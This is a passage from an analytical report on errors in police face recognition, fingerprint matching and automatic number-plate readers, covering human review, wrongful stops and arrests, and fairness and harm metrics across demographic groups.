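People may miss a larger share of false matches when these are rare. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite an experiment in which people missed 25 per cent of mismatched faces when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50 per cent when only a tenth were. In London about one live alert in 200 is false, so an officer may go months without seeing one. Better software could therefore reduce false alerts while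 making officers less likely to notice those that remain. However, officers can ask for a name or a document, which the people in these experiments could not do.

### How an algorithm's answer changes human judgment

Reviewers often know the algorithm's conclusion before they reach their own. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured the effect of this on 343 volunteers, who judged 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, supposedly from a computer or another person. For each pair, the label read "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half.

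Volunteers who saw no label wrongly accepted 19 per cent of the pairs that showed different people. With the label "same person" they accepted 25 per cent, and with "different people" 17 per cent. They also recognised more of the true matches with the "same person" label (72 per cent) than with the "different people" label (66 per cent). Their ability to tell faces apart hardly changed. Like a change of threshold, the label altered how much similarity people required before they called two faces a match.

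This effect is modest. Even when the label was wrong, volunteers rejected three quarters of the false matches, and they would probably have made most of their errors without the label, because people are not very good at comparing unfamiliar faces.

Advice from an accurate algorithm improves human decisions on average. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged pairs of faces, saw the answer of a system that was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent. They would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer the system gave, but a human check is meant to correct the system's mistakes, and they would have corrected none.

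Participants were poor at correcting the system's mistakes. The system was wrong about six pairs, which gave them 774 chances to overrule it. In 138 of these cases, or 18 per cent, they switched from a correct answer to the system's wrong one, most often when their own answer had been a guess. The faces had disappeared from the screen by then, so a reviewer who could look again might do better. But *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) found that participants often failed to correct the system's errors even when the only errors were on pairs that more than 89 per cent of people judge correctly unaided.

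In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, people who saw only "match" or "mismatch" on the screen leaned more towards "match", and were more overconfident about difficult pairs, than people who saw the similarity score. But seeing the score did not make people more accurate overall, and it can mislead them in a different way.

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a picture of a robber beside three candidates, all presumably innocent. The candidates' confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 were randomly assigned. Participants thought whichever man had the 98 looked most like the robber, but they were no more likely to pick him as the culprit. Nearly three quarters identified one of the three as the robber.

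In a second task, the researchers gave each candidate a random biographical detail. The man said to have committed similar crimes received 51 per cent of the picks, and the man said to have served in the Coast Guard received 23 per cent. Many police databases consist of mugshots, so reviewers may well know that a candidate has a record. The participants had no training, and most failed an attention check. But many real users also lack training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report that found untrained staff at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 face searches.

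### Faces too small to recognise

Most of these experiments used fairly clear photographs. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) tested how well people match the small faces that security cameras often record. They showed 100 untrained people 320 pairs of mugshots, with one photograph in each pair shrunk until the pupils were only 5 to 30 pixels apart. They chose pairs that were hard for an algorithm, to imitate the strangers on a candidate list. They then ran the algorithm ArcFace on the same pairs.

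| Pixels between the pupils | People correct | People's average certainty | Algorithm correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

At 10 pixels, people did about as well as chance but were almost as certain as at 30. Their score at 5 pixels was below 50 per cent partly because the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. The algorithm did far better than people at 10 pixels and above, but even worse at 5.

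A human check may therefore be weakest when investigators most need it. If a reviewer looking at a tiny face is effectively guessing, their second opinion adds very little, and their confidence doesn't indicate that the match is right. Forensic specialists might do better than these volunteers, but they can't recover details the camera never recorded.

### What specialists and teams can do

The strongest evidence for human review comes from Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*. They showed forensic examiners, other specialists and untrained students 20 difficult pairs of photographs, 12 of the same person and 8 of different people. The students had a median accuracy of 68 per cent. Examiners did better as a group, and the best algorithm performed about as well as the best humans.

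The researchers then combined judgments by averaging participants' ratings. Groups of examiners were substantially more accurate than individuals, and one examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners. According to UNSW's version of the same article by White, that combination achieved perfect accuracy on the test. The test had only twenty pairs, too few to show that the combination would rarely make mistakes elsewhere, and none of them came from a search of millions of faces. Still, the result shows that people and software can correct each other's errors.

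Later work supports the view that specialists have skill. Noyes (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face*, reports that 61 examiners and 39 professional teams outperformed untrained people at comparing masked faces with unmasked ones. The source of this skill is less clear. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* attributes it to rigorous training and professional experience rather than innate ability alone. In the Australian study, however, years of service did not predict accuracy, and individual staff scored from 20 to 85 per cent. Whatever the cause of these differences, an agency could probably gain a lot by testing its reviewers and choosing the best.

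How a human-algorithm team works matters as much as who is in it. Phillips and colleagues combined separate judgments from the examiners and the algorithm. In the experiments where people saw the algorithm's answer first, they usually did worse than the algorithm alone. Police reviewers normally see the algorithm's answer first too, because they start from a list it has ranked. A force that cites the success of human-algorithm teams to defend its own review should therefore show that its reviewers reach their judgments separately from the algorithm.

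### Why agreement can add so little

The wrongful arrests showed that when an algorithm matches an innocent man because he resembles the culprit, the same resemblance can mislead a witness. The witness's agreement is therefore not independent evidence.

The results of the lineup experiment can illustrate the difference this makes. Suppose that police find 200 suspects by face search, of whom 100 are guilty and 100 are innocent lookalikes, and show each one to a witness in a lineup. Witnesses pick about 55 of the guilty suspects. The number of innocent suspects they pick depends on how closely the lookalikes resemble the culprits:

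- If the lookalikes are like those from the 500-image database, witnesses pick about 8 of them, so 13 per cent of the suspects they pick are innocent.
- If the lookalikes are like those from the 24,000-image database, witnesses pick about 20, and 27 per cent of the suspects they pick are innocent.
- If the lookalikes are as convincing as the culprits themselves, witnesses pick 55, and half of the suspects they pick are innocent.

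A witness's pick multiplies the odds that the suspect is guilty by the rate at which witnesses pick guilty suspects divided by the rate at which they pick innocent ones. That factor is 6.7 when the innocent suspects are lookalikes from the smallest database, 2.7 when they are from the largest, and 1 when they are perfect doubles. Half of the suspects were innocent, so with perfect doubles a pick adds no information and the chance of guilt stays at 50%. A court that knows only that a witness picked the suspect can't tell which factor applies.

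An officer who compares the two photographs sees only pairs that the algorithm has already judged similar. Multiplying the algorithm's error rate by the rate at which people confuse random strangers would therefore give the wrong error rate for the whole process. Mueller and colleagues report earlier evidence that people and algorithms tend to make errors on the same pairs of faces.

Merino and colleagues suggest that people can notice differences in hair, ears or the outline of the face that an algorithm may not use. Human review can therefore catch some false matches, especially obvious ones. But hair is an unreliable guide. In the lineup experiment, students learning a man's face sometimes rejected real photographs of him because his hairstyle had changed.

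Stewart and Kukucka propose hiding the scores and criminal records from reviewers, shuffling the candidates, and having a second reviewer check the result without knowing the first one's answer. These measures would stop one judgment from influencing another, but the judgments still wouldn't be fully independent, because both reviewers would be looking at the same lookalike.

They also propose adding to candidate lists the faces of people known to be innocent, such as similar-looking people who had died before the crime. At present, a police force can't tell from the list itself when a reviewer has picked the wrong person. With these faces included, the force could count how often its reviewers pick one and begin to measure how well its human check works.

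## Fingerprint searches and number-plate readers

Similar prints from different people can fool fingerprint examiners too. In 2004, three FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert all matched a print from a terrorist attack to the wrong man. Number-plate readers can also lead police to the wrong person, although matching exact characters seems less prone to error than comparing similar prints. Police have stopped innocent drivers at gunpoint because a camera misread one character, and in other cases after it read the whole plate correctly.

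### Brandon Mayfield and the Madrid bombings

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked Interpol to help identify them. The FBI's software compared one of the prints with millions on file and returned 20 candidates. An FBI examiner concluded that the print came from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon. A second examiner confirmed the match and a unit chief agreed, according to *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General.

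Agents watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home and office, but found nothing that specifically linked him to the bombings. On 6 May they arrested him as a material witness, someone a US court can detain because it may need their testimony. On 19 May the court's expert agreed that the print was his. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, after two weeks in jail. The FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May and apologised.

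Daoud's prints were not in the database the FBI searched, so this was a non-mated search and all 20 candidates were wrong. Examiners compare the points where ridges end or fork. Ten of these points in the print from the bag were consistent with both men's fingers in position, direction and the number of ridges between them. The inquiry attributed this similarity partly to the size of the database and the power of the software. Such software looks for the most similar prints on file, so its candidates include what the inquiry calls "the closest possible non-matches".

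The inquiry found no systematic study of how often two people's prints are this similar, though anecdotal reports suggested that it is extremely unusual. One famous mistake doesn't show that fingerprint searches often go wrong. But, as with faces, a computer searching millions of prints can find a resemblance too rare for an examiner to meet in ordinary casework.

### Reasoning back from the suspect's print

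Besides the resemblance, the error came from what the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General calls circular reasoning. After finding ten similar points, the examiners began to see more of them in murky parts of the print from the bag, because they knew from Mayfield's print what to look for. They ended up with at least 15 points. Spain and several other countries used a minimum of 12, so a 12-point minimum would not necessarily have prevented the error.

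The examiners also relied on tiny details such as the shapes of pores. None of these details matched Daoud's finger, so the examiners had apparently mistaken distortions for real features. The whole upper left part of the print did not match Mayfield's. FBI rules forbid an identification if the examiner cannot explain every difference. The examiners explained this one as a separate touch, perhaps by another person, although the ridges ran consistently across the gap. They also had a plausible explanation for each of the other differences, but the inquiry concluded that they needed too many such explanations to be certain.

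Some outside experts suspected that the examiners had trusted the software too much. The inquiry disagreed, because the first examiner had run searches for at least seven other prints from the Spanish case without identifying anyone. He could evidently reject a whole list of candidates, but he failed to reject an unusually close lookalike.

The second examiner knew that a colleague had already declared a match. The inquiry could not establish whether this influenced him, and noted that the court's expert reached the same conclusion despite having no reason to defer to a colleague. But that expert also knew the FBI's answer, because his task was to review it. All four experts were looking at the same resemblance, so their findings were not independent.

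The inquiry recommended that examiners write down the features of a crime-scene print before they see a suspect's, and that the FBI adopt procedures for blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion. The first measure directly addresses circular reasoning, but neither would have removed the ten points that really were similar.

### Spain's negative result

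The FBI had a chance to catch the mistake on 13 April, more than three weeks before the arrest, when it learned that the Spanish laboratory had compared the prints and reached a negative result. Two days later the FBI laboratory repeated that it was "absolutely confident", without having tried to find out why the Spanish disagreed. On 21 April one of its examiners met the Spanish police in Madrid to explain the match. The FBI laboratory never gave the prints to an examiner who had not already taken a position. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General blamed the laboratory's overconfidence in its own staff.

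Mayfield is a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. The examiners knew neither fact when they made the match, but knew both by the time Spain disagreed. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements. The inquiry concluded that Mayfield's religion was not the main reason the FBI stuck to its match, but that it probably contributed. An error rate for the matching process would not reveal this kind of unfairness, because the unfairness arose after the match, when the FBI was deciding how seriously to take evidence that it was wrong.

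### Misread plates and wrong records

An automatic number-plate reader photographs a passing vehicle, converts the image of its plate into characters and checks them against a "hot list" of vehicles that police want to find. It can flag an innocent driver if it misreads the plate as one on the list, or if it reads the plate correctly but the record is out of date, contains a mistake or belongs to a different vehicle. A supplier's accuracy figure for reading characters covers only misreadings.

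The second kind led to one of the best-known stops. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, pulled over Brittney Gilliam, who was taking her sister, daughter and nieces to get their nails done. The system had flagged her car as stolen. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the stolen vehicle was a Montana motorcycle with the same plate number. Gilliam was driving an SUV with Colorado plates. CBS News reports that officers made the family, including her six-year-old daughter, lie face down on hot pavement. According to PBS, they kept their guns drawn for about three and a half minutes and handcuffed some of the girls. The city's police later settled a lawsuit for $1.9 million.

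Every character on the plate matched, so this would have counted as a success in a test of character reading. The error was relying on the plate number without also checking the state. An officer who compared the record with the vehicle could have seen that only one was a motorcycle.

An alert that police forget to delete can cause the same harm. In August 2026 police near Milwaukee stopped Amber Newell at gunpoint twice in one week because an alert linked her car to a homicide. Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake* reports that police should have deleted the alert days earlier, but a staff member never cleared it. She lost two jobs because of the stop, according to FOX 13 News Utah's *Woman hires attorney after Flock camera database error leads to gunpoint stop* (2026).

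In September 2026, a camera in Gunnison, Colorado, misread one character of Kimberly Yadon's number plate, which made her car look stolen. The plate on the list belonged to a trailer. Yadon was driving her daughter and another 15-year-old home from a bonfire. Focal News' *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint after Flock camera misread* (2026), which cites the police report and body-camera video, says that the officer twice asked dispatchers to check the plate. They found no record of a stolen car either time, but he stopped her at gunpoint.

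The two kinds of error can also combine. Police in California recorded a stolen New Jersey plate, 34 03 DTM, as "34 DTM". According to an account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, a camera in Minnesota failed to read the small middle digits of another plate, 34 10 DTM, and produced the same incomplete number. Police tracked the driver, a motoring journalist, for days before stopping him.

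### How often alerts are wrong

Flock Safety supplied the cameras in the Milwaukee, Gunnison and Minnesota cases. It has claimed accuracy figures from 93 to 99 per cent, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working*, calculates that at 99 per cent accuracy, the cameras would make 200 million mistakes in the 20 billion vehicle scans they carry out each month. Nearly all of those mistakes would be harmless, because most misread plates don't match a plate that police are looking for.

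The share of alerts that are wrong is a better measure of the risk. The Roseville Police Department in California reviewed 1,427 alerts for stolen cars and vehicles linked to felonies, and found that 1,011 of them, or 71 per cent, were misreads. Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026) reports that the alerts date from 2023 and 2024. Flock says the installation was unusual because it had older hardware and its cameras were higher and further from the traffic than the company recommends. The figure may therefore be much worse than is typical.

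Roseville's 71 per cent is the share of alerts that were wrong, not the share of plates the cameras misread. Cameras that read 99 per cent of plates correctly could produce the same result. In an invented example, a million cars pass, four of them wanted, and the cameras misread about 10,000 plates. If one in a thousand of those misreadings matches a plate on the hot list, the system produces ten false alerts and four true ones, so 71 per cent of its alerts are wrong. As with face searches, rare targets raise the false share of alerts, and a longer hot list gives misread plates more chances to match.

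The errors affected some drivers more than others. Roseville's cameras kept misreading a 9 on one innocent driver's plate as an 8, which matched the plate of a stolen car each time. Likewise, a few volunteers in the face recognition tests accounted for most of the false alerts.

Roseville police counted the other 416 alerts as correct matches, but only in the sense that the plate matched the list. Some of those cars may no longer have been wanted. The best evidence on that kind of error is the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), which covers alerts from cameras inside police cars in August and September 2025. In 161 alerts, officers confirmed that the plate had been read correctly but then found that the car was not stolen. In the same period, alerts led to the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles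 and to 74 arrests.

Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?* repeats a press calculation that gives the cameras an "error rate" of 32.3 per cent. The calculation divides the 161 cars that police found were not stolen by the sum of those cars and the 337 that police recovered. "Error rate" is misleading because the cameras had read all 161 plates correctly. The calculation also leaves out misreads and thousands of alerts on which officers recorded no action. Some reports state that police pulled over all 161 drivers, but that is not in the review. The inspector general also warned that the records of officers' actions were incomplete. A safer summary is that police found about one car that was not stolen for every two they recovered.

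404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that the force, in its response to the review, said such errors generally happen because other police forces or owners are slow to clear a plate after a car has been found. The cameras in the police cars came from Axon, not from Flock, which some news coverage blamed. Changing suppliers would not fix the problem if the new cameras used the same lists, but making entries expire automatically might. Plates that Los Angeles police enter by hand drop off their list after three days, whereas the county sheriff's entries stay until somebody removes them. With automatic expiry, however, police may lose track of a car they still want.

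### Checks that work better than they do for faces

An officer may be unable to tell that two similar faces belong to different people, but almost anyone can compare two number plates if the picture is clear. Roseville requires dispatchers to compare the photograph with the listed plate and officers to read the plate on the vehicle itself. The Roseville Police Department says that none of its 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. The count is the department's own but plausible, and it suggests that a simple check can make even a very inaccurate system fairly safe, although the officer in Gunnison ignored a check that had given the right answer.

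Reading the plate again cannot reveal a wrong record. To catch one, Roseville's dispatchers must ask the agency that listed the vehicle whether it is still wanted. This check may fail if the agency's record is also wrong. Gadget Review's *Database Error Leaves Colorado Driver Facing Repeated Police Stops* describes a man whom police stopped repeatedly because a court clerk had entered his plate on someone else's warrant. Local police suppressed their own alerts after two stops but could not remove him from the statewide list.

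Police can also use the cameras to look for a type of car, which is more like searching for a face. San Diego police jailed Hugo Parra for a month after he rode in a car that roughly matched the description of one used in an attempted carjacking, according to Ars Technica's *Man jailed for a month despite Flock showing he was 5 miles* (2026). They did not have even a partial plate number. He argues in his lawsuit that police should have known from the camera's timestamp that it was a different car.

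### Where group differences can come from

Plate-reading software does not compare faces, so a driver's race cannot directly cause it to make more errors for Black drivers than for white drivers. The risks can still be unequal if cameras are more common in some drivers' neighborhoods or if police treat some drivers differently after an alert.

Evidence on the first point is mixed. *Surveilling Surveillance* (2021) used street-level photographs to estimate the number of surveillance cameras in 16 large cities. It found more of them in neighbourhoods where most residents belong to ethnic minorities, even after allowing for the type of area, but did not establish why. It counted cameras in general, not plate readers. In Los Angeles, the location of fixed plate readers depends partly on who pays for them. Two council districts and donations from homeowners' associations funded 188 of the 298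 that police can use. The roughly 1,500 patrol cars with readers, however, scan plates wherever officers drive.

A lawyer for Gilliam's family, who are Black, told ABC 17 News that the stop involved racial profiling. In Gunnison, the officer patted down a Black boy but not Yadon, who is white, or her daughter, who is Black and whom he knew from her school. Race could explain the difference, but so could the boy's sex. Individual stops cannot show whether police treat Black drivers worse after false alerts. To find out, police would need to record every stop that follows an alert, including who was in the car and whether the alert was right. The Los Angeles inspector general has recommended standard records of such stops, which would at least allow a count of the drivers police stopped by mistake.

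## Measures that show who is harmed and how much

Alsayed (2026) argues in *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* that overall accuracy is a poor measure of police face recognition because it hides how errors are divided between groups and between false positives and misses. Alsayed recommends measuring the false positive rate and the miss rate for each group, and the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

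The argument is sound, but the paper's data add little to it. They come from a general classification system that Alsayed does not name and that may not have compared faces. The system was right 75.47 per cent of the time, and its false positive rate ranged from 20 to 35 per cent across racial groups and from 25 to 46 per cent across age groups. We cannot infer from these figures how often a police search returns a stranger. The overall error rates imply that the correct answer was "yes" in about 53 per cent of the test cases. Accuracy is far more misleading when the correct answer is rarely "yes", as on a street where one person in 10,000 is on the watchlist.

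Alsayed also proposes that outsiders audit these systems using only their outputs, since suppliers often keep the software secret. An auditor would still need to know which outputs were wrong, and police rarely record that.

### Summaries of the gap between groups

The most direct alternative to an average is a list of each group's FPIR at the threshold the system actually uses. These are the rates for the six groups in the UK test of the national database's search tool:

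| Threshold | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 20.9% | 15.8% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 48.0% | 38.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

Six numbers are easy enough to read, but a buyer comparing dozens of algorithms will want fewer. Several summaries are available. If x₁ to xₙ are the FPIRs of n groups, then:

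- Worst rate = max(x)
- Gap = max(x) − min(x)
- Worst-to-best ratio = max(x) ÷ min(x)
- Worst over geometric mean = max(x) ÷ (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)
- Gini coefficient = the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs of groups ÷ (n × (n − 1) × the mean of x)

Economists have long used the Gini coefficient to measure income inequality. Howard, Laird and colleagues adapted it to biometrics in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022). The coefficient is 0 when every group has the same error rate and 1 when all the errors fall on one group. The formula above corrects for small numbers of groups, as does *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (2024) for voice recognition. For comparing more than two groups, the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), includes the Gini coefficient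 and the worst rate divided by the geometric mean. NIST describes both as mandatory under the standard.

For the UK search tool, the summaries come out as follows:

| Threshold | Worst rate | Gap (percentage points) | Worst-to-best ratio | Worst over geometric mean | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 9.9 | undefined | undefined | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 36.9 | 24 | 4.5 | 0.57 |
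| 0.70 | 71.6% | 63.2 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 0.41 |

When the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.7, both ratios and the Gini coefficient improve, although the false positive rate rises for every group. It rises fivefold for white men and not quite twofold for Black women, so the ratio between them shrinks. A supplier could truthfully say it had cut the disparity by almost two thirds, even though the gap between the two groups' rates grew from 37 to 63 percentage points. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) explains that the size of an absolute gap depends on the overall level of error, while a ratio is relative.

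At 0.8 the test found no false positives for white men, so both ratios require dividing by zero, since a single zero makes the geometric mean zero too. Zero rates are most likely with good systems and with tests that divide people into many groups. While the ISO standard was still a draft, Vemury and Howard (2022), in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, listed zero error rates as an outstanding question. NIST also publishes the worst rate divided by the ordinary average, which still works when one group's rate is zero. But the worst group's own rate raises that average, so with six groups the result can never exceed six, however unequal their rates are.

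The Gini coefficient can also be calculated when a group's rate is zero, unless all the groups' rates are zero, as they were at a threshold of 0.9. But it depends on how the tester divides people into groups. For the UK tool at a threshold of 0.8, it is 0.72 for the six groups, 0.57 for the three ethnic groups and 0.43 for the two sexes. Howard and colleagues warn that someone could "cheat the system" by merging groups, and recommend that testers report which groups they used and how large they were.

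None of these summaries shows which group is worst off. If white men and Black women swapped rates, every number in the second table would stay the same. A useless system can also score perfectly. Vemury and Howard point out that an algorithm would count as "very fair" if it declared every pair of faces a match.

The Gini coefficient is also zero for a police search without a threshold, because every group's false positive identification rate is 100 per cent. But when the National Physical Laboratory gave the six groups equal weight in such searches, 20 per cent of the top-ranked strangers were Black women and 13 per cent were white men.

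Some researchers combine false positives and misses into a single fairness score. Howard and colleagues tried one such score on NIST's results for 126 algorithms. False match rates were so much smaller than miss rates that they hardly affected the score unless they received over 99 per cent of the weight. The researchers' own score avoids this problem by combining the Gini coefficients for the two kinds of error, but it still doesn't show which kind is unequal. Reporting the two separately therefore seems better. Howard and colleagues plotted their combined score against each algorithm's overall miss rate and discarded any algorithm that another one beat on both, which left nine. Choosing among these nine can mean accepting more misses for less inequality, since one missed 0.22 per cent of true matches and had an inequality score of 0.54, while another missed 0.38 per cent and scored 0.37.

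### Differences that small samples hide or create

At a threshold of 0.85, the UK tool's false positive rate was 1.2 per cent for Black women, 0.4 per cent for Asian men and zero for the other four groups. The National Physical Laboratory considered these differences too small to be statistically significant. The test included only 60 Black women, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the groups face equal risk.

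A rate of zero has the same limitation. If a test of n independent searches produces no false positives, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. The test probably included about 840 non-mated searches for white men, so their true rate at a threshold of 0.8 could be as high as 0.36 per cent. At that limit, the rate for Black women would be about 28 times as high. The true rate for white men could even exceed 0.36 per cent, because ten photographs of one man do not count as ten independent searches.

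Small samples can also produce meaningless differences between groups. Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, divided the people in a standard set of photographs into four groups by the first letter of their names. In the results presented as representative, the false positive rate was 5 per cent for one group and 10 per cent for another. Initials may be loosely related to ethnicity, but they are very unlikely to have caused a twofold difference.

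Alsayed ran this experiment to show that fairness measures conflict. Two of them did, since raising the threshold shrank the gap in false positives but widened the gap in misses. In the representative results, however, the four groups rank in the same order on accuracy, false positives and misses, which contradicts Alsayed's conclusion that the measures differ on which groups do worse.

The practical remedy is to publish each rate with its margin of error and the number of people tested. The ISO standard has sections on uncertainty and sample size.

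### Counting false positives

A rate is a risk per search, so it leaves out how many searches there are. NIST gives the expected number of false positives for a group as:

False positives = non-mated searches × FPIR

The next table applies this to 100,000 non-mated searches with the UK tool, divided among the six groups in proportion to arrests in England and Wales. Police do not publish how many of their searches are non-mated, so the total is illustrative.

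| Group of the person in the probe image | Searches | False positives at 0.80 | False positives at 0.75 | False positives at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 675 | 20 | 141 | 324 |
| Asian men | 7,236 | 384 | 1,143 | 2,793 |
| Black women | 1,012 | 100 | 390 | 725 |
| Black men | 8,584 | 34 | 532 | 2,300 |
| White women | 13,307 | 13 | 426 | 1,983 |
| White men | 69,186 | 0 | 1,107 | 5,812 |
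| Total | 100,000 | about 550 | about 3,700 | about 13,900 |

Black women have the highest false positive rate at every threshold, but searches for Asian men produce the most false positives at 0.8, and searches for white men produce the most at 0.7. Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.7 improves both ratios but adds about 10,000 false positives. Evaluations should therefore report absolute counts alongside ratios. They should also include the rates, because counts alone can make a small group's high risk look unimportant.

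For database searches, a force also needs to count false positives by the candidate's group, because the candidate is the person at risk. The National Physical Laboratory measures this with selectivity, the average number of candidates that a non-mated search returns. Unlike FPIR, selectivity counts all five people on a list of five strangers. The laboratory also estimated whom the system would return if police searched for a cross-section of the population of England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would be 15 per cent of the top-ranked strangers, although Black people of both sexes are 4 per cent of the population.

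Dividing such counts by the number of people on file from each group would give the average risk to someone in the database. A force should also record how many people have had more than one false match.

### From false positives to expected harm

Most false positives harm nobody, because a reviewer rejects them. To estimate harm, a force would have to include what happens next:

Expected harm = the sum over all groups of (non-mated searches × FPIR × chance that police act on a false match × severity)

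For a database search, the selectivity for each group of candidates should replace the false positive identification rate (FPIR). Howard and colleagues similarly describe police face recognition as having two kinds of error, each with a probability and a harm to society.

Severity needs a scale. One simple unit is the time that a person loses, with a five-minute conversation counting as 1:

| What happens | Example | Time held | Weight |
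|---|---|---|---|
| Police take no action | Four of London's ten false alerts | none | 0 |
| Brief conversation | The other six | under 5 minutes | up to 1 |
| Longer stop | Shaun Thompson | 30 minutes | 6 |
| Arrest and a day or two in custody | Robert Williams | about 30 hours | 360 |
| Weeks in custody | Brandon Mayfield | 2 weeks | about 4,000 |
| Months in jail | Angela Lipps | 163 days | about 47,000 |

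Suppose that the UK tool produces 550 false positives a year at a threshold of 0.8. Police question one in 50 of these people for half an hour, hold one in 1,000 for 30 hours, and hold one in 100,000 for as long as Lipps was held. These chances are invented. The questioning would contribute 66 units of harm a year, the short detentions 198, and the long detentions about 260 on average. About half the expected harm would come from the long detentions, which would happen about once in 180 years. A force that reviewed a single year's records would almost certainly find no long detention and underestimate the expected harm by about half, so forces need to pool their records over many years.

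The chance that police act also matters for equality. If officers are twice as likely to act on a false match when the person belongs to one group, that group's expected harm doubles even if the algorithm's error rates stay the same.

Critics could call the weights arbitrary, and time is a crude measure of harm. The police in Aurora who stopped Brittney Gilliam's family kept their guns drawn for three and a half minutes, which would count for less than 1 on this scale. Robert Dillon spent one night in custody, but people still ask him about the accusation. The hundredth day in jail may also do less harm than the first.

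But some comparisons hold under very different weights. If severity grew only with the square root of time, Lipps's detention would still count for as much as 217 five-minute conversations, while the ten false alerts in London led to only six conversations in a year. When a decision depends on the weights, the force can publish the result under several sets so that critics can see which assumption they disagree with. Reporting only an accuracy figure avoids the argument over weights but effectively counts every error as equally bad.

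### The terms that nobody records

Laboratories measure only one of the four terms in the estimate, FPIR, and usually with better photographs than police have. Police could estimate the number of non-mated searches by following up a random sample of searches, but no UK figure exists. Forces also don't publish how often officers act on a false match. Evidence of severity comes mainly from cases that reached a court or a journalist.

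In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to work out whether wrongful arrests from face recognition are becoming more common relative to its use in the United States, and classed the trend as "unclassifiable". Documented cases gave them only a minimum number of wrongful arrests. They estimated that about 27 per cent of jurisdictions used the technology in 2024, but the latest survey dated from 2020, so the true share could have been anywhere from 20 to 41 per cent. State and local police run most of the searches, but the researchers found no inventory of them.

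The same method worked for self-driving cars, because their operators must report certain crashes to a federal regulator. Mengesha and colleagues estimated about 9.4 incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. They suggest that a disclosure requirement could help with face recognition too. A useful requirement would cover the number of searches as well as wrongful arrests, since a rise in wrongful arrests could mean that police search more.

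### Setting missed matches against false ones

An estimate that included only false positives would always favour switching the system off. The cost of missed matches has the same form:

Cost of misses = the sum over all groups of (mated searches × (1 − TPIR) × chance that the match would have helped × severity of the result)

Missing a match could lead to another death if the crime is murder, but may do almost no harm if it is a minor theft. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes a workshop in which most groups accepted live facial recognition for "high-harm crime" but not for minor offences such as cannabis use. In effect, they gave missed matches different weights depending on the crime.

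The UK test allows a rough calculation of what a stricter threshold would cost. With searches in proportion to arrests, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 would avoid about 510 false positives per 100,000 non-mated searches and add about 1,800 misses per 100,000 mated ones. The decision then depends on how many searches are mated:

- If half of all searches are mated, the stricter threshold is worth it only if an average false positive costs at least 3.5 times as much as an average miss.
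- If 15 per cent are mated, it is worth it if a false positive costs at least 0.6 times as much as a miss.

The average harm from a false positive includes cases where reviewers reject the match, and the average harm from a miss includes cases that a correct match would not have solved. So neither side of the 2024 argument over the UK threshold could show that it was right without knowing the outcomes and the mated share, which is the share of searches where the person is in the database.

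The distribution of errors between groups would also change. Searches for white men would account for about 69 per cent of the added misses but none of the avoided false positives.

### Equal error rates or equally reliable alerts

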